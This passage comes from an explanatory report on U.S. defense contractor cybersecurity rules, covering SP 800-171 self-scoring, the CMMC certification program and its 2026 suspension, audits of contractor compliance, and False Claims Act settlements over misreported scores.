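They also leave room for judgment. A strict assessor might take off another 3 points because the shop can hardly identify unauthorized use of its server without logs. The department sees only the total, so it can't distinguish a company missing seven safeguards worth 5 points each from one missing 35 worth 1 point each. Both score 75, though the first is probably much easier to break into.

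### The score requirement moves in 2026

On February 1, 2026, the department began buying under rewritten rules adopted by class deviation. Summit 7's *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020*, a post by a company that sells compliance services, reports that the new rules removed the basic self-assessment and the duty to upload its score. Government staff can still carry out medium and high assessments. The May 7 edition of the published regulation, DFARS's *204.7303 Procedures* (2026), still told contracting officers to verify a posted score before award.

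Self-scoring continues under CMMC, which uses nearly the same method. But the department's July 2026 instructions allow, but do not require, buying offices to ask for a CMMC self-assessment. A contract can therefore bind a supplier to all 110 requirements without making it post a score.

### Why the standard froze at Revision 2

The clause tied contractors to the current version of SP 800-171, which caused little trouble at first because Revision 1 added only one requirement and Revision 2, in 2020, changed none.

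Revision 3, which NIST published on May 14, 2024, was a much larger change. It reduced the number of requirements from 110 to 97 but not the work involved, because NIST merged some old requirements into longer ones and added new ones, for example on supply chain risk. It also left blanks for the buying agency to fill in, such as how many failed logins should lock an account.

On May 2, twelve days before publication, the department issued a class deviation that held contractors to Revision 2 instead of the version in effect at the time of the solicitation. The department said it wanted to give industry time for an orderly transition. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarizes the deviation.

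The department had practical reasons for the deviation. Without it, a company could have had to meet Revision 2 under last year's contract and Revision 3 under this year's, on the same server. The scoring method assigned points only to Revision 2's requirements. The department was also finishing its CMMC regulation, which was based on Revision 2. That regulation cites a fixed edition, so the department needs a new rulemaking to change editions, and the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* still refers to Revision 2.

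The clause was supposed to update automatically as NIST revised the standard, but the department turned off automatic updating the first time it would have mattered. Any buyer that ties contracts to an evolving standard will have to choose between following each revision, which makes suppliers and assessors keep relearning the rules, and staying with one version, which lets the rules fall behind the threats.

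The clause contains other outdated wording. The June 2026 version names Revision 2 but keeps the old phrase "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued" after it. It also still sets a compliance deadline of December 31, 2017.

### Preparing for Revision 3

In April 2025, the department published a memo with the values it wanted in Revision 3's blanks. Contractors could start planning, and assessors would have one set of values to check. The memo left Revision 2 as the binding contract standard.

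The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a proposal for government-wide purchasing rules, has since adopted these values so that contractors would not face different ones from different agencies. According to the proposal, the department will add them to its CMMC regulation through a separate rulemaking. Until then, contractors are preparing for a standard that their defense contracts don't require.

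### The rule for every other agency

Civilian agencies also send CUI to contractors, but they have never had a common clause for protecting it. The FAR Council proposed one on January 15, 2025, more than 14 years after the executive order. It proposed a revised version on June 23, 2026, as part of the FAR rewrite, and allowed 30 days for comments. The revised version follows the defense clause more closely on reporting and is less demanding of contractors in several other respects.

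| Term | January 2025 proposal | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Version of SP 800-171 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
| Time to report a CUI incident | 8 hours | 72 hours |
| Suspected incidents | Included | Left out |
| Employee training | Prescribed | Contractor decides how |
| Contractor's liability for incidents | Stated in the rule | Deleted |
| Government checks on compliance | Set out in the clause | Left to ordinary contract administration |

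Each agency would have to list the CUI a contract involves, and how the contractor must handle it, on a standard form. Companies had long asked for this. Wiley, in *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), expects the rule to apply SP 800-171 to a broader group of contractors than ever before. The rule would cover commercial products and services, except off-the-shelf items.

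A bidder that does not meet every requirement would have to list the unmet ones in its bid and attach a plan to fix them. The buying agency would learn which requirements are unmet, which a defense score does not show. However, the proposal has no scoring system and no routine check that the list is complete. Civilian agencies would be roughly where the Defense Department was in 2017, relying on contractors' own statements, though more detailed ones.

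The rule was still not final in early October 2026, when *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) described it as "nearing the finish line". If the Council finishes before the Defense Department moves to Revision 3, a company that sells to both the Navy and a civilian agency could have to meet Revision 2 for the Navy and Revision 3 for the civilian agency. Under the proposal, a contractor that cannot comply because of a conflicting law or regulation must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. That provision would not help much here, because a company can usually meet both versions if it pays for the extra work.

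## Why did the Pentagon add certification, and why did it suspend it?

By 2019, the Defense Department required its suppliers to meet SP 800-171 but had no reliable way to tell which of them did. It created CMMC to make them prove their compliance. For most suppliers, the program added no security requirements beyond those already in their contracts. The department announced the program, suspended it to simplify it, wrote it into regulation, enforced its first phase, and then suspended the rest in July 2026.

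### The first design

The Pentagon published the first version of its certification program in early 2020 and wrote it into contract rules that September, in the same interim rule that made contractors post their scores. Precision Federal's *CMMC 2.0 for SBIR AI Offerors*, a small contractor's guide for other small firms, describes that version as having five levels, an outside assessment at every level and "maturity" practices on top of SP 800-171. A firm that held nothing more sensitive than delivery schedules would have needed an outside assessor, just as a firm with missile drawings would.

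Suppliers objected at once. Many argued that the program was too complicated and would burden small businesses, subcontractors and newcomers most, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. The department also had to build an assessment industry from nothing before it could certify anyone.

On November 4, 2021, the department suspended this version to streamline it, according to *See Ya, CMMC. Hello, CMMC 2.0* (2021), a client note the law firm Taft published that week. The replacement, CMMC 2.0, has three levels. Companies without CUI assess themselves, as do some companies with it. Outside assessors check the rest.

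The redesign greatly reduced the number of firms that would need an assessor. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance software company, puts the defense industrial base at 200,000 to 300,000 organizations, and nearly all of them would have needed an assessor under the first version. The department estimated that about 76,000 would need one under the second, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, a law firm's analysis. That is still at least a quarter of the base. The department took three more years to turn the design into law.

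### Two rules and three levels

CMMC rests on two regulations. The department issued the program rule in October 2024, and it took effect that December. It sets out the levels, the assessors' role and the conditions for waivers. The contract rule took effect on November 10, 2025 and added a CMMC clause to the DFARS. Between those two effective dates, the Trump administration told agencies to cut ten regulations for every new one. According to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official working on the program, said that spring that she still had "a hope and a prayer" of finishing the contract rule by mid-year, a target she missed by a few months.

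| Level | Who needs it | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors holding federal contract information, meaning nonpublic information about the work that is less sensitive than CUI | The FAR's 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Contractors holding CUI | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor or a third-party assessor, every three years, depending on the contract |
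| 3 | Contractors on the highest-priority programs | Level 2, plus 24 requirements from a companion standard, SP 800-172 | A third-party assessor for Level 2, then government assessors |

At every level, a company official must also sign a statement each year that the company still complies. If a Level 2 company misses a statement, its assessment lapses. The signature gives the government a record of who vouched for the company and when, which matters if someone later sues under the False Claims Act.

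CMMC is also stricter about unfinished work than the older rules, which set no deadline for completing a remediation plan. Level 1 allows no such plan. Under section 170.21 of the program rule, a Level 2 company needs at least 88 of the 110 points and can defer almost no requirement worth more than 1 point. A company that qualifies with minor gaps gets "conditional" status and has 180 days to close them. If it does, its final status lasts three years from the date it received conditional status.

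The machine shop's first round of fixes brought it to 98 points, above the 88-point minimum, but it still does not scan for vulnerabilities, a 5-point requirement that it cannot defer. Under the 2020 rule, the owner could have posted the 98 and won the Navy order. Under CMMC, he gets no status until the shop is scanning and its own staff use multifactor authentication. He would then have 180 days to adopt validated encryption and test the incident plan.

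### Four phases

The department planned to introduce these checks over three years, so that suppliers could prepare and the assessment industry could grow.

| Phase | Start date | What it added | After July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Third-party assessment for many Level 2 contracts | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | On hold |
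| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC terms in all covered contracts, including option periods | On hold |

The start dates were less strict than many suppliers believed. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, told contractors in June 2026 that the new terms could start to appear in solicitations on November 10. Not every company had to hold a certificate by then. But some buying offices had already put third-party requirements into solicitations during Phase 1, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

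Main contractors moved early as well. In April 2026, a missile unit of L3Harris asked its CUI-handling suppliers for proof of certification by July 30, according to Secureframe. CSIS found that main contractors were also asking small subcontractors for Level 2 even if their work did not involve CUI, in case it later did. The department had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, but subcontractors have to meet their customers' requirements.

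### July 13, 2026

Four months before Phase 2 was due, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its top acquisition official, Michael Duffey, each signed a memo suspending it. Davies wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the industrial base quickly. She said high compliance costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated timelines were driving small firms and newcomers away from defense work. Duffey told reporters that industry could not build fast enough while "drowning in peacetime paperwork", according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

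Much of the case for the suspension came from the Small Business Administration (SBA). Its administrator, Kelly Loeffler, had toured small manufacturers and heard about CMMC more than any other subject. In a release that day, the SBA (2026) estimated that certification could cost a small firm $593,800 in total and that Phase 2 would have required more than 120,000 small businesses to seek compliance. Davies told reporters that the later phases could cost small businesses more than $7 billion a year. She also said that about 100 approved assessors were too few for the more than 100,000 companies that needed an assessment.

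Congress had also been pressing. Davies said CMMC came up in every meeting she had on Capitol Hill. She had not yet told the Cyber AB about the suspension when she briefed reporters, and neither she nor Duffey ruled out canceling the program.

Besides postponing the date, the memos allow buying offices to ask only for self-assessments until the review ends. Contracting officers must delete third-party and Level 3 requirements from open solicitations "as soon as practicable", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). They must also remove these requirements from signed contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled modification. Officials may not grant waivers during the review.

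### What stayed in force

The duty to meet Revision 2 of SP 800-171 did not change. Companies whose contracts call for Level 2 must still assess themselves, close their gaps within 180 days and sign every year. The Department of War also kept "select government-led assessments", in which its own staff check a limited number of companies.

Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that CMMC had two aims, independent verification and full compliance. The memos removed the verification but kept the stricter rule on unfinished work. Because companies must now vouch for their own compliance to stay eligible, the two lawyers expect the risk of False Claims Act suits to grow.

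The suspension may also give defendants a new argument, that the department no longer regards CMMC compliance as material. *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, raises this defense and predicts disagreement about it. The department's repeated insistence that the security requirements still matter weakens the argument. A contractor would have a better case if it had misstated something that only the suspended phase required.

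The memos did not tell main contractors to drop the requirements they had set for their suppliers, and some kept them. Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their buyer before canceling an assessment. Lockheed Martin still lets suppliers that report a Level 2 assessment of either kind skip its own security questionnaire. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC services, already held a Level 2 certification or were still working toward one. People who answer a CMMC vendor's survey are probably more interested in certification than most suppliers.

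### Whose cost is it?

The SBA published cost figures of $593,800 for a small firm that needs a third-party assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. In *Rulemaking by Memo*, the fullest critique of the suspension, McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) argue that about two-thirds of the larger figure is the cost of security controls that contractors have been required to implement for years and still are. The suspension defers only the $205,200 difference.

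Even that looks high next to the Pentagon's own estimates.

| Estimate for one company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SBA, with third-party assessment | $593,800 | Total cost of compliance |
| SBA, with self-assessment | $388,600 | Total cost of compliance |
| Pentagon, small company | About $102,000 | Initial third-party assessment and signed statement, including about $31,000 for the assessor |
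| Pentagon, 2024 rule as cited by Pillsbury | $104,670 to $117,768 | Third-party assessment |

The Pentagon's cost figures leave out new equipment, security staff and repairs to a deficient network, because contractors with CUI were supposed to have paid for these by the end of 2017. CSIS finds the assumption reasonable but adds that the repairs can cost more than the assessment.

The subtraction is legally correct, but it doesn't fully describe what small manufacturers faced in 2026, because many of them had never spent the $388,600. Ramish and Prince report anecdotal evidence that many small suppliers are still far from full compliance. For such a company, an assessment means paying by a deadline to meet an obligation that nobody had enforced. Small firms could truthfully say that CMMC would cost them most of $600,000, although critics would be right that the firms already owed most of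 it. This puts the department in an awkward position, because the suspension saves a company more than the price of an assessment only if the company keeps working without safeguards it has promised to have.

Federal News Network, a trade news outlet, reached a similar conclusion from the department's own files. Its October 26 investigation, "DoD's reasons for CMMC pause falling apart in face of RFI responses", drew on internal summaries of 997 replies to the department's request for industry comments, 509 of them from defense suppliers. According to *CMMC Pause*, an account of the investigation by the security vendor Hive Systems, respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also cited the price of outside assessments. Because the summaries count complaints rather than dollars, they can show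 that the assessor's fee was one cost among several but not how large a share it was.

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led the first version of the program, also opposed the suspension. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) wrote that this was no time to loosen the standard. She was defending her own work, and most of the program's other defenders also have a stake in it because they sell assessments, software or advice. The SBA, on the other side, has its own interest because its job is to promote small business.

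Who ends up paying depends on the type of contract. Bostjanick had warned in 2025 that contractors would pass their costs on and that program budgets would have to rise. A company whose contract reimburses its costs can often pass them on directly, but one with a fixed-price contract has to estimate them in advance and include them in its bid. A newcomer has to pay before it has won a contract. CSIS suggests federal loans that firms would repay through their contract rates. In July, a Senate bill proposed grants of up to $100,000 each from a $50 million fund. That would cover 500 full grants, while 76,000 companies were due to need an assessor.

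### Were there too few assessors?

Davies's comparison of 100,000 companies with 100 assessors overstates the shortage. The 100 are assessment firms, and CSIS counted 92 of them in late 2025, with 633 certified assessors on staff. Her 100,000 companies exceed the department's earlier estimate of 76,000, and not all of them needed certificates by November.

McLaughlin and Rishikof go further and deny that there was a shortage of assessors. Using the Cyber AB's monthly counts, they calculate that assessors issued 1,666 Level 2 certifications between November 2025 and June 2026 and could have issued 2,939 at half capacity. The department had expected only about 500 in the first year.

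Some assessors were idle while most companies did not yet need a certificate, but that is little evidence of whether there would have been enough assessors once companies did. If 76,000 firms have to renew every three years, assessors must complete about 2,100 assessments a month. On the critics' own assumptions, assessors working at half speed could complete a little over 400 a month by June, so perhaps 800 at full speed. The workforce would have had to more than double by the end of the rollout. That was possible, since demand was rising and the rollout had two years left. But GAO had warned that the Pentagon had not shown whether the workforce could meet demand, and that using waivers to cover a shortage would undermine the program's purpose. These figures support a slower schedule better than a sudden stop.

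### Checks at one point in time

Davies's third objection was that an assessment shows a company's security on only one day. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She wanted continuous checks that keep pace with the threat, which is also the argument behind the FedRAMP redesign. She added that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a production line running if hackers attack the machines that control it.

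Both criticisms are fair, but neither is a reason to prefer self-assessment to the third-party check it replaced. A self-assessment every three years is also a snapshot, and it is done by someone who works for the company. The yearly signed statement is CMMC's closest thing to a continuous check, and it existed before the suspension. The complaint about production lines would justify adding requirements.

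Through the Cyber AB, the chief information officer's office gave assessors further reasons for the suspension. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions five, including undefined CUI and outdated standards. The department is responsible for both, because its own offices decide what to mark as CUI and it kept contractors on Revision 2 when NIST published a newer version.

McLaughlin and Rishikof also criticize Davies and Duffey for writing about barriers, burden and red tape in the memos without mentioning China, Russia or espionage, even though the theft of military designs was the reason for the program.

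### Can a memo suspend a regulation?

The department adopted both CMMC rules after publishing drafts and taking public comments. An agency must generally follow the same process to change such a rule, and neither rule has changed. McLaughlin and Rishikof therefore doubt that two memos could lawfully suspend certification.

They concede the department's best defense, that the program rule contains a phased schedule and an agency may usually slow a schedule down. Ramish and Prince offer a second defense, that the contract rule let buying offices decide, for the first three years, whether a given contract needed a CMMC level, so the memos could count as an instruction on how to use that choice. This defense is weaker for contracts that already contained the third-party requirement, because the memos ordered officers to remove it. McLaughlin and Rishikof think the ban on waivers is the clearest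 fault, because the program rule lets senior acquisition officials decide waivers case by case and the memo forbids them to use that power. The ban has little practical effect while no buying office can impose the requirement that a waiver would lift.

The likely plaintiffs would be assessors and companies that had spent money preparing for the November date. A court might grant relief only to those who sued, and the department could fix most of the problem by putting its eventual reform through the normal process. For a supplier deciding whether to invest in compliance, the legal outcome matters less than the fact that the department halted certification in a day after spending about five years writing it into regulation.

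### The responses and the options

On the day of the suspension, Davies gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the program. Its members came from her office and from acquisition, research, legal and other parts of the department. The department also published a request for information, with responses due by August 14. Five of its seven questions were about cost and burden. In one question, reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department asked whether self-assessments had led companies to a more dynamic approach to security or were "performed only for compliance purposes".

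Davies reported more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and said more than half of respondents favored pausing Phase 2 and seeking some reform. Her count combines two positions, though a company could want reform without a halt. It also covers only people who chose to answer a request about reducing burdens. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, asked the department to run the program better without postponing or weakening the requirements. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, wanted more flexible requirements and easier access to the department's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

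The trade groups and the SBA's advocates both complained that government offices mark CUI inconsistently or not at all, so contractors cannot tell which computers the rules cover, and main contractors impose Level 2 on everyone to be safe. The Pentagon's technology office acknowledged in a LinkedIn post that inconsistent marking had caused "operational friction". The 2010 executive order was supposed to solve this problem. Clearer marking would cut costs for companies that never needed Level 2, without reducing security.

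In late October, the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported. According to Hive Systems, the simpler ones are better CUI marking, more consistent guidance for assessors and a clearer account of which systems an assessment covers. Others would take longer:

- accepting work that a company has already done under another security framework
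- changing the time allowed to close certain gaps
- moving to Revision 3 of SP 800-171
- restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form

The last option would bring third-party assessors back for fewer contracts. As of October 30, the department had approved none of these steps and had set no new date for Phase 2.

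## How honestly do contractors report their own compliance?

Since the July 2026 suspension, the Defense Department has again relied mainly on contractors to report their own compliance. A company can fall short of SP 800-171 without lying about it, since the 2020 rule let it post a low score and still win contracts. Government inspections give fairly good evidence that many contractors fall short. The evidence on how many misreport their compliance comes mostly from lawsuits and is much thinner.

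### The 2019 audit

In June 2018, the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to check whether contractors were protecting CUI on their own networks. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported its findings in July 2019 in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*.

The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that held defense contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contractor had no CUI or the CUI sat on government equipment, and they added one contractor they had examined before. One of the resulting ten used government equipment, so the technical findings cover nine companies. At each, the auditors looked at how people logged in and how the company handled known software flaws and stored data. Where a company scanned its network for flaws, they compared two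 scans taken about two to four months apart.

| Weakness | Number of contractors |
|---|---|
| Sessions stayed open too long, or the system did not limit failed logins | 8 |
| Some or all users could log in without multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Weak passwords | 7 |
| Known flaws not fixed on time | 6 |
| CUI on removable drives not protected | 6 |
| Activity reports not produced or reviewed | 3 |
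| Users had more access than their jobs required | 3 |
| No scanning for vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Weak physical security | 2 |

All nine companies fell short on multifactor authentication when the audit began, and two fixed the problem before it ended. One administrator said the technology was a financial hardship for small businesses. Officials at another company thought their locked doors made multifactor authentication unnecessary. A third company would have had to set up 200 workstations by hand, and it still had not finished 18 months after auditors first raised the problem.

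Software flaws lasted even longer. At one company, a July 2018 scan found 638 vulnerabilities, and 432 remained in September. Of those, 370 were critical or high severity, and one had been public since December 2015. SP 800-171 requires a remediation plan for flaws that a company can't fix promptly, but this company had none. An official there said keeping a full list would take too much effort. At another company, an official said there were too many flaws to track.

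The department's buying offices had not checked any of this before or after awarding the contracts. Often they did not know which contracts involved CUI, so they could not have known which contractors to check.

The auditors did not select the nine companies at random, so the results cannot supply a failure rate for all 12,075 companies. They also counted password failures against the department's internal minimum of 15 characters, but SP 800-171 sets no minimum length, and the chief information officer's staff rejected the recommendation to impose one on contractors. The other failures are harder to dismiss, because all nine companies had the security clause in their contracts. None had yet posted a score, since that duty began in 2020, so the audit showed that companies had broken their security commitments but could not show whether they would report scores honestly. According to GAO's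 *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the department started CMMC in response to the audit.

### Later inspections

The DoD Office of Inspector General found the same weaknesses in a February 2022 audit of ten universities and research contractors. Five did not protect CUI on removable drives, four left inactive accounts open, and three did not find and fix vulnerabilities in time. Contracting officers had again failed to verify compliance.

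The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (November 2023) compared five of the office's audits, covering 29 contractors. Four audits found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and four found contractors that had not dealt with vulnerabilities in time. An audit was counted if at least one contractor had the weakness, so the counts show that the weaknesses recur but not how many contractors have them. The office also helped the Justice Department investigate five contractors suspected of misrepresenting their compliance, and all five had failed to deal with vulnerabilities in time. By October 2023, DoD had not carried out 24 of the office's recommendations on overseeing contractors, some of them four years old.

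The larger numbers come from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), the government team that carries out medium and high assessments. In 2022, its director, John Ellis, said that three-quarters of the 220 contractors assessed over the previous three years had failed to implement baseline controls. They had to sign agreements to fix the problems, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, an article on a news site run by the security company Synack. This is the best published estimate of noncompliance, but the center decides whom to assess, so the 220 may not be representative of the tens of thousands of companies with CUI. A failure rate also puts a company with a few gaps in the same group as one with 80.

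In *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (2022), DIBCAC officials Jennifer Henderson and William Spence listed the ten requirements that companies most often failed to meet. Federally validated encryption came first and multifactor authentication second. The list also included fixing known flaws, scanning for vulnerabilities, three logging duties and testing the incident response plan. The machine shop that falsely reported a score of 110 had most of these gaps. Several of these requirements are among the most heavily weighted, so a company that misses them can't honestly report a score near 110.

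### What contractors say in surveys

Companies that sell compliance services have paid for most of the surveys, and they gain customers when contractors feel unprepared. Two of the surveys came out in August 2026, a month after the suspension.

The managed security provider CyberSheath has commissioned polls from Merrill Research for several years. In 2022, virtually none of the 300 contractors polled came close to a perfect score (IT Brew, *Virtually no defense contractors are meeting the DoD's cybersecurity standards*, 2022). In the 2026 poll, the average self-reported score reached 51, the highest so far, but confidence in the scores' accuracy fell 24 points (SamSearch, *Defense Contractors Report Highest Cybersecurity Scores Amid Confidence Decline*, 2026). Only 1 percent of respondents felt completely prepared for certification (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their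 Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*).

The average score of 51 is evidence of some honesty, because it is well below CMMC's 88-point minimum and many respondents must have admitted to failing. This fits poorly with the idea that nearly everyone claims to be compliant, though people may be franker with a pollster than with a government database.

*273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* reports a survey by Kiteworks, which sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data. Of the 273 contractors surveyed, 96 percent were confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny, but only 29 percent had both a current posted score and a FedRAMP-authorized platform. Kiteworks treats the gap as contractors who can't support their claims. That overstates the problem, because a company that keeps no CUI in the cloud needs no such platform, and the defense clause accepts cloud services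 that meet equivalent requirements without being authorized. The test also favors companies that buy products like the one Kiteworks sells.

*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) found the CyberSheath and Kiteworks surveys consistent, but their confidence levels differ. If CyberSheath's figure fell by 24 percentage points, it can now be no higher than 76 percent, compared with 96 percent for Kiteworks. The questions or the samples must have differed a lot, so neither figure is very reliable.

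A more useful result comes from contractors that outsiders have tested. In another 2026 survey, covered by MeriTalk, only 63 percent of contractors that had been through a third-party assessment said they passed on the first attempt, even though 97 percent had used outside help to prepare. Companies that have never prepared for an outside check probably do worse.

### MORSECORP's score

The best-documented case of a wrong score involves MORSECORP, a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts. The company admitted the facts below in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025).

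| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | MORSECORP is using an outside email host without making sure that it meets FedRAMP's moderate baseline or equivalent requirements |
| January 21, 2021 | It posts a score of 104 |
| May 2, 2022 | It hires a cybersecurity consultant to find its gaps |
| July 27, 2022 | The consultant reports a score of -142, with about 22 percent of controls implemented |
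| January 19, 2023 | A whistleblower sues |
| March 9, 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about the company's cybersecurity |
| June 15, 2023 | MORSECORP replaces the 104 with a third-party score of 57 |
| October 2023 | Its score reaches 82 |
| May 2024 | Its score reaches 110 |

The two scores are 246 points apart on a scale that spans 313, a gap too large to be explained by a few disputed readings of the requirements. A contractor can't calculate a score without a complete written security plan for its systems, and MORSECORP didn't have one until January 21, 2021, the day it posted the score of 104.

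The delay hurt MORSECORP's position most. A company that posts a wrong score by honest mistake has a defense, but MORSECORP had its consultant's score by July 27, 2022, and left the 104 in the database for almost 11 more months, until three months after the subpoena.

According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, the whistleblower was MORSECORP's head of security. He alleged that executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply and that false statements had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. MORSECORP did not admit those allegations, but it did admit what it had posted, what the consultant told it and which requirements it had not met. It paid $4.6 million plus interest, half of it restitution. The whistleblower's share was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6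 Million*.

Under the 2020 rule, MORSECORP could have posted its true score of -142 and stayed eligible for contracts. It may have worried about how buyers would react, but posting a false score gave it no formal advantage. CMMC sets a minimum score, so a company that assesses itself and falls short at 70 now has a stronger reason to inflate its result.

### A perfect score and a government check

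LOGZONE, a contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. DIBCAC gave the company -170 in a medium assessment finished in February 2024, according to the company's settlement agreement with the Department of Justice. LOGZONE paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle claims over two Navy contracts. The department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

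Even a medium assessment, which is mostly a paperwork review, can expose a very inflated score. The government also alleged that LOGZONE still lacked some controls in March 2025, 13 months after the assessment. If the Navy kept paying in full during those months, the company could have argued under *Escobar* that the requirement was not material. The case settled, so no court will decide that question.

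### Drawing the boundary around the problem

A company does not have to lie about any single requirement to get a misleading score. It can choose which computers the score covers.

A company can honestly draw a narrow assessment boundary and save a lot of money. SP 800-171 mainly concerns systems that handle CUI, so a company may move its CUI to a few well-protected machines and leave the rest of the office out of the assessment. The machine shop could keep its Navy drawings on one secure laptop and score only that laptop. But if the drawings still arrive through the ordinary email account and the lathes still read them from the old server, the shop's score of 110 leaves out unprotected copies of the same drawings.

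The Justice Department made a more extreme accusation against Georgia Tech in a 2024 complaint. It alleged that the university had posted a score of 98 for its whole campus although it had no campus-wide system, and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. It also alleged that a lab doing defense research had gone years without antivirus software on its computers. Georgia Tech replied that the research involved no protected information and needed no cybersecurity restrictions. The university settled for $875,000 in September 2025, so no court ruled on either position.

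The two sides disagreed partly about which information the rules covered. If a buyer marks documents carelessly, a contractor acting in good faith can leave out a system that should be inside the boundary.

### Plans that nobody finishes

In 2017 the department accepted a remediation plan as part of implementation, so a company could describe its gaps truthfully and then do nothing about them, though the completion date it gives can still be false.

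The Justice Department alleged that Penn State gave misleading dates for meeting security requirements on 15 contracts and subcontracts for the Defense Department and NASA between 2018 and 2023. According to the government, the university admitted in its submissions that it had not met some requirements, but it did not pursue its plans to meet them. It paid $1.25 million in October 2024. Unfinished plans may be common, but they are hard to prosecute. A contractor that misses a date can usually blame a supplier or a budget, and a prosecutor has to show that the contractor never meant to meet it.

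CMMC's 180-day limit on remediation plans makes this tactic harder, but companies that self-assess decide for themselves whether they have closed the gaps.

### Template documents

Consultants and software vendors sell ready-made security plans and policies. A small company can sensibly start from a template, since many of the requirements are the same for everyone, but the document is misleading if it describes things the company does not do. For example, a shop with 30 employees might file an incident plan that assigns duties to a "security operations team" it has never had.

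MORSECORP's records show why a company might be tempted to overstate its compliance. Its consultant proposed 72 remediation plans, of which 28 called only for documents, 13 only for technical work, and 31 for both. A company could buy the 28 sets of documents in a week and make real progress. It could also buy documents for the 31 plans that required both, skip the technical work, and look finished to anyone who checked only the paperwork.

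None of the settlements discussed here was based on a security plan copied from a template. In the closest case, the Justice Department alleged that Raytheon had no security plan for an internal development system it used on defense work. It is much easier to prove that a plan is missing than that it was copied and never followed. A high assessment is better suited than a medium one to catching copied documents, because inspectors ask staff to demonstrate controls.

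### Cloud services without the required security

MORSECORP admitted that from January 2018 to September 2022 it did not make sure its email host met the FedRAMP standard that the defense clause sets for cloud services. The Justice Department made a similar allegation against Penn State. This violation is easy to commit because ordinary business email works well for sending drawings, and it can go unnoticed for years. It is also relatively easy to prove, because investigators can look up whether the service is authorized.

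A false claim by the seller of a cloud service is more serious, since every customer relies on it. On December 9, 2025, a federal grand jury in Washington indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor for major government fraud, wire fraud and obstructing federal audits, according to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). She had overseen security assessments and authorizations for a cloud platform used by the Army and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and State. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that between March 2020 and November 2021 she falsely claimed the platform had the controls required by FedRAMP and the Defense Department's own cloud rules, and hid its deficiencies during an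 audit.

The indictment does not name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) identified it as Accenture Federal Services. Prosecutors would have to prove the charges beyond a reasonable doubt. If the charges are true, outside assessment was not enough to prevent the misreporting, because someone inside the company controlled what auditors saw.

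### Settlements and what they establish

The table lists the main False Claims Act settlements over defense contractors' security since 2022.

| Contractor | Settled | Payment | Government's main allegation | Whistleblower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misstated its compliance to win contracts | Yes |
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls and plans it did not pursue | Yes |
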